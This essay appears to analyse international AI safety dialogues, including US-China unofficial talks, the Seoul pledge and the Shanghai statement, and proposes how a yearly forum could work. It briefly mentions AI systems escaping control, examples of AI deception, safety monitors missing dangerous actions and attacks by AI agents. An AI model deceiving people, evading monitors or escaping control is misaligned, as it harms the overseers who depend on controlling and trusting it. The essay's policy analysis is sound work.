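Official talks between the United States and China often stall, but unofficial ones can continue in the meantime. In May 2026, China announced that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to start a dialogue on AI, but no official talks had followed by mid-September. Meanwhile, Chinese think tanks and technology companies were talking to their American counterparts, as Olcott, Leahy and colleagues report in *لماذا تختلف أمريكا والصين حول مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, the Arabic version of a Financial Times article. Participants said both sides feared very powerful AI systems that could escape control,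 but said competition made it harder to agree on safeguards.

Public events can easily damage such talks. That month, Dario Amodei also called for keeping advanced chips from China in his essay on slowing AI development. Xiao Qian, whose institute at Tsinghua University had taken part in the unofficial talks, said the essay had worried and disappointed Chinese experts because it seemed to leave less room for cooperation than they had expected.

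### Where the meetings differ

The network of AI institutes is the only one of the six that regularly produces new test results. The Singapore Consensus summarises existing research. The scientists in Shanghai cited examples of deception by AI systems, but used them to support recommendations. At the UN, delegates and experts mostly stated positions. A moderator in Geneva gave each panellist three minutes to answer a question, which is too little time to examine the evidence for a policy.

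The network's tests may also help governments in a crisis. AI Safety Asia (2026), a non-profit that held a session on AI crises at the New Delhi summit, argues that joint testing builds the trust regulators need to call each other and compare what they know before a dispute escalates. This is plausible, since people who have run a test together know whom to call. However, China was not a founding member, so the network has done less to build trust between China and other governments, where a misunderstanding could be most dangerous.

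Developers bring information to a meeting but can also influence its conclusions. Chris Meserole of the industry's Frontier Model Forum sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. Its text includes only points with broad support, so a few determined companies might be able to keep a topic out by opposing it. Readers would see a shorter list of priorities without knowing why.

Consensus texts usually hide disagreement, but the UN publishes transcripts, so anyone can compare what two governments said. A joint test can also reveal disagreement. If one institute's automated scoring finds that a model refused 90 of 100 harmful requests and another's finds 70, readers can see from the gap that something is wrong with the scoring or the translation. They would miss the problem if the institutes published only a sentence both could sign, such as "the model refused most requests".

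Few of the meetings check whether earlier promises were kept. The Seoul pledge is easier to check than most because specific companies promised to publish a specific kind of document. Nobody could check a declaration that governments will "work together", since almost any meeting would count as fulfilling it.

### Do the dialogues change anything?

Before the New Delhi summit, Bengio told Transformer that he did not expect a treaty, but that such events help countries coordinate informally. Informal coordination leaves few records, so the best way to test his claim is to try to trace a later decision to an earlier meeting.

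The Bletchley Park summit's influence is the easiest to trace because the summit led to the International AI Safety Report. Some evidence suggests that the report influenced legislation. In July 2026, Tanner and colleagues held a closed discussion and published a summary of it. According to the summary, the incident-reporting rules in California's SB 53 draw partly on the report. Participants also noted that the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law.

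If they were right, a decision at a British summit affected rules in California and China within three years. But the summary does not identify the speakers or quote the laws, and legislators could have taken such general categories from elsewhere. It also does not show that the rules have prevented any harm.

The Seoul pledge had a more direct result, since 12 companies have published safety frameworks. But Anthropic and OpenAI had already published theirs in 2023, so the pledge cannot have caused those two. It is a plausible cause of the other ten, alongside customer pressure and the prospect of regulation. SaferAI's low scores for the frameworks also suggest that a company could keep its promise without doing much.

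The influence of IDAIS is harder to show. The Shanghai statement called for keeping advanced AI under human control. In November 2026, Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Chinese officials had met the scientists in Shanghai and may have passed the idea on, but the phrase is common.

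Suppose there was an 80% chance that Xi would have used such words without the Shanghai meeting, and that he would certainly have used them if it had influenced him. Someone who had put the chance of influence at 30% should then raise it only to about 35%. A draft of his remarks that cited the Shanghai statement would be much stronger evidence.

The unofficial talks of September 2026 came just before an official agreement. People familiar with the American government's discussions had expected little on AI from that month's summit between Trump and Xi, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the leaders agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents and planned a dialogue for November. The researchers and companies in the unofficial talks may have helped bring this about. However, the leaders had already agreed in May to start a dialogue, and that summer's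 attacks by AI agents gave them another reason to act. The timing does little to show which of these led to the agreement.

The agreement may not lead to much. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, asking whether the text defines an "incident" and who would be at each end of the line. Without a definition, one government might report a stolen model while the other expected to hear only about attacks on power stations. The two leaders met again on November 19 and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. By early December, there seemed to be no public account of a separate session of the new AI dialogue.

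### The case for and against closed meetings

People can admit more in private. An engineer who says at a public conference that their company's monitors miss a fifth of dangerous actions may lose their job and help an attacker. In a closed room, the same remark could prompt an engineer from a rival company to explain how to fix the problem. Rivals also need to know each other before an emergency. The Straits Times quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche asking how either government would convince the other that a break-in by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. A scientist who already knows someone on the other side may be more likely to get a quick answer and believe it.

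Former American officials say that discussions on AI safety give Washington useful insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. They may be right, but Chinese participants can read this argument too. If they think the Americans have come to look for weaknesses, they have a good reason to say less. Keeping the talks secret from the public therefore does not guarantee that participants will be candid with each other.

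The organisers of a closed meeting also decide whose views are heard. *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026) reports that AI Safety Connect, which holds two gatherings a year, invited about 300 people to a meeting at the UN in September 2026. A government or charity without an invitation has no chance to object. This adds to an existing imbalance. Costa Rica's representative said in Geneva that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, are not meaningfully engaged in the main international discussions of AI governance.

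Tanner and colleagues held their discussion under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it, so nobody can hold a speaker to a promise. The published summary is frank. For example, it records the view that China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization was more an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and that participants disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously without evidence of human-level AI.

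However, readers cannot tell whether a comment came from a diplomat, an academic or an employee of an AI company. This matters because Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all donate to the Brookings Institution, which published the summary. Brookings says its donors do not influence its findings, and their gifts are unrestricted. Even so, readers would judge an argument against disclosure differently if they knew it came from a Google employee.

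Private talks between companies can also end without an agreement. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. If they had run the tests and published the results, outsiders would have learned more about the models than they could from private talks.

### What a yearly forum could use

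The drafting rounds in Singapore would suit a thematic forum well if organisers also published the comments they rejected and their reasons for rejecting them, so that a company could not quietly remove a finding. Company staff could comment like anyone else but should not sit on the committee that decides what goes into the report.

The forum could also hold closed discussions as long as its estimates did not depend on them. Suppose an engineer tells the imagined cyber forum in private that a company's monitors miss one attack in five. The members could ask the company for its logs or arrange for another team to test the monitors. If they could do neither, they would leave the figure out of their calculations and report only that they could not check how well the company's monitors work. After each closed session, they would publish the names of all invitees, attendees and funders.

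A joint test would also be worth copying, especially if Chinese and American institutes each ran it on their own country's models. They would agree on the tasks and scoring in advance, and would not have to exchange model weights. A third institute could repeat part of each test on models that anyone can download. The forum could then investigate any differences in the scores.

Issuing joint statements with policy demands, as IDAIS does, would conflict with the forum's work. Members who had publicly called for a ban on a kind of system would find it harder to conclude a year later that they had overestimated the danger. Sceptics might also refuse to join. Members could still campaign under their own names, but the forum's report should keep to the risk and the evidence for it.

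The forum should not show its findings privately to ministers or executives in time for them to ask for changes, because it has to persuade the public that nobody softened its conclusions. IDAIS can take a finished statement straight to officials because it wants to persuade them. Companies could still check a draft for errors and dangerous details, but the forum should publish their requests for changes and release the report to everyone on the same day.

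Finlay's proposal for tracking progress would fit a yearly report more easily than a UN dialogue that may meet only once more. The forum could keep a list of specific promises, each with a name, a date and a test for whether it had been kept. The entry for Mistral would record that the company promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish a safety framework and had not done so by July 2026. Every year, the forum would ask the company for an explanation and print its answer, or note that it had not replied.
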